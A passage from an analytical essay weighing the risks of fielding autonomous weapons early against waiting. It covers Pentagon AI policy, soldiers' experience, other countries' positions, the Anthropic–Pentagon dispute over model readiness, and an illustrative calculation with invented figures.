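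Replanning makes the remaining work harder. Testers can check a drone's fixed plan, but an agent that revises its plan according to the commander's intent has to infer what the commander would want in circumstances nobody mentioned, and testers have to measure how often it is wrong. A year is a short time for that, although Scout AI could reduce the work by limiting its first product to a few kinds of order.

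Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with landmines. He has argued that there is no moral high ground in using a mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes older weapons are harmless. But landmines are among the least discriminating weapons, and in the blue truck case the realistic alternative is a drone whose operator marks the target. Luckey would need to show that his software performs better than that operator.

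Other makers see less need to remove the operator. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, said in 2024 that neither Congress nor anyone else wanted fully autonomous weapons that make the final decision to kill. His company sells software that flies aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link, so it can profit from autonomy without letting the software choose targets. The same is true of the Ukrainian drone companies that leave the final decision to a person.

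### Pressure to move fast

In the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people want. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" requires an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

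The strategy also aims to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. If testers had only those 30 days to show that a model causes no more than one wrong engagement in 10,000 strikes, they would need about 1,000 error-free trials a day. Most of the department's AI will write reports and search files, which does not require such a test. An autonomous weapon would still have to pass its own review.

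Under a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, the officials who approve them are to count delay as a risk. This is sensible for the base with the sleeping soldiers, because another three months spent approving a laser leaves them exposed for three months, and an ordinary safety review might never record that danger. But approvers may find it easier to count days of delay than wrong engagements that have not happened yet, such as the laser firing on an aircraft carrying patients to the base after misidentifying it as a drone.

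At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component. A single command could improve reliability if it collected results from every service, so that the Army learned within days of a fault found in a naval drone. But the command would also have a strong interest in fielding the weapons it was created to use. Because the Pentagon's test office has been much reduced, fewer people outside the command could challenge its judgment.

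### Officers who have made the decision themselves

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who have had to decide whether to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight.

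Ramos had three sources that all agreed, and his case shows how little such agreement can prove. He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, which he considers too chaotic and deceptive for software. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from context. Ramos says that "AI computes; it does not judge", so he thinks more data and computing power will not solve this.

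A critic could use the story to argue against Ramos, who had training, air support, radio contact and experienced men and still got it wrong. If a machine had been right more often in such battles, his men would have been safer with it. Ramos offers no measurement to rule this out, and one incident cannot show how often soldiers or machines err.

Immediately afterwards, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This supports another part of his case, because no machine could have done that in his place, however accurate it was. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is much less to confuse them, so his position is closer to Michael's missile example than the title of his article suggests.

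Surveys indicate that his caution is not unusual. In 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at US war colleges about various AI-enabled systems. They tended to trust a system more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose and operated under human oversight. The drone that hunts "any enemy vehicle" by itself lacks at least the last two of these qualities. But the survey measured attitudes to systems described on paper, and officers who had worked with a good one for a year might answer differently.

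### Britain, China and Ukraine

Other governments have also avoided naming an error rate. Britain said in its 2022 defence AI policy that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts limits that people set beforehand as a form of control, so someone need not approve each strike. A British commander could perhaps send a drone to destroy one rocket launcher on a particular track before dawn, but an order to "keep the airfield safe" would be much harder to reconcile with the policy.

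In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it combined several features, including no human control at any point during its use and no way to stop it once started. Almost any drone that could be recalled would escape the ban, even if half its strikes hit the wrong target. The proposal lets China support a ban in principle without giving up much that a military would want. American officials can also point out that it would not prevent the competition Michael worries about.

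Ukraine has the most to gain from fielding autonomous weapons early. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation and later its defence minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. More than three years later, though, Ukrainian manufacturers still leave the final decision to a person. This suggests that the software's limits have kept them from full autonomy at least as much as principle has. Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about American plans, because Ukraine needs cheap drones with small onboard computers, while the Pentagon can afford far more computing power.

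### Where the parties really disagree

Developers and military officials have made similar public statements about whether today's language models are ready to choose targets without supervision. Amodei says they are not. Hegseth called his concerns understandable, Parnell denied wanting such weapons, and Michael spoke of autonomy that will be real "someday", with early versions appearing now. Scout AI expected to need at least another year. The disagreement is mostly about which uses should count as weapons. If Anthropic and the Pentagon listed specific orders, they might find they agree about the missile in space and the general order to protect an airfield, and differ only on cases in between, such as a swarm that hunts vehicles on an empty battlefield.

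The two sides disagree much more about who should decide when a model is ready. The Pentagon has a good claim, because it knows the mission, is responsible for the result and can run its own tests. According to the record in the California case, the department and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not supervise these evaluations.

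But the developer knows things that such tests may miss, and a customer in a hurry may not want to hear them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now also count as a supply-chain risk. An AI developer could state the orders and conditions for which it considers its model fit, and a named official could sign for any use beyond them. Aircraft makers similarly publish the speeds and loads their aircraft can safely bear, and an air force that exceeds them takes responsibility for doing so. This arrangement would not satisfy Anthropic if it objects to taking any part in uses beyond those limits. It would work for other developers only if they could say a model is not ready without losing all their government business.

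The remaining question is whether waiting costs more lives than fielding early. Let S be the number of lives a weapon would save each month compared with current methods, and W the number of people it would wrongly kill each month. If the military waits m months, the additional deaths are:

m × (S − W)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Laser that protects a base from drones | Drone that searches for enemy trucks |
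|---|---|---|
| Lives saved each month | 10 | 1 |
| People wrongly killed each month | 0.1 | 3 |
| Effect of waiting six months | About 59 more deaths | 12 fewer deaths |

The memo that counts delay as a risk can therefore be right about some weapons, and Amodei's refusal right about others. Whether waiting would save lives in the case of the truck-hunting drone depends heavily on W, which nobody has publicly measured. If the drone wrongly killed 0.3 people a month instead of three, waiting six months would lead to about four more deaths instead of preventing 12.

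The formula counts all deaths equally, but the law does not let a commander accept unlimited deaths among farmers just because the drone saves more soldiers. The formula also assumes that a weapon's record stays the same from month to month. A fault shared by a whole fleet could kill 50 people in one night after a year without an error, and S could become much larger if an enemy fielded its own drones first. Anthropic gives more weight to the shared fault and Michael to the enemy's drones, but neither has published an estimate of how likely the danger they emphasize is.
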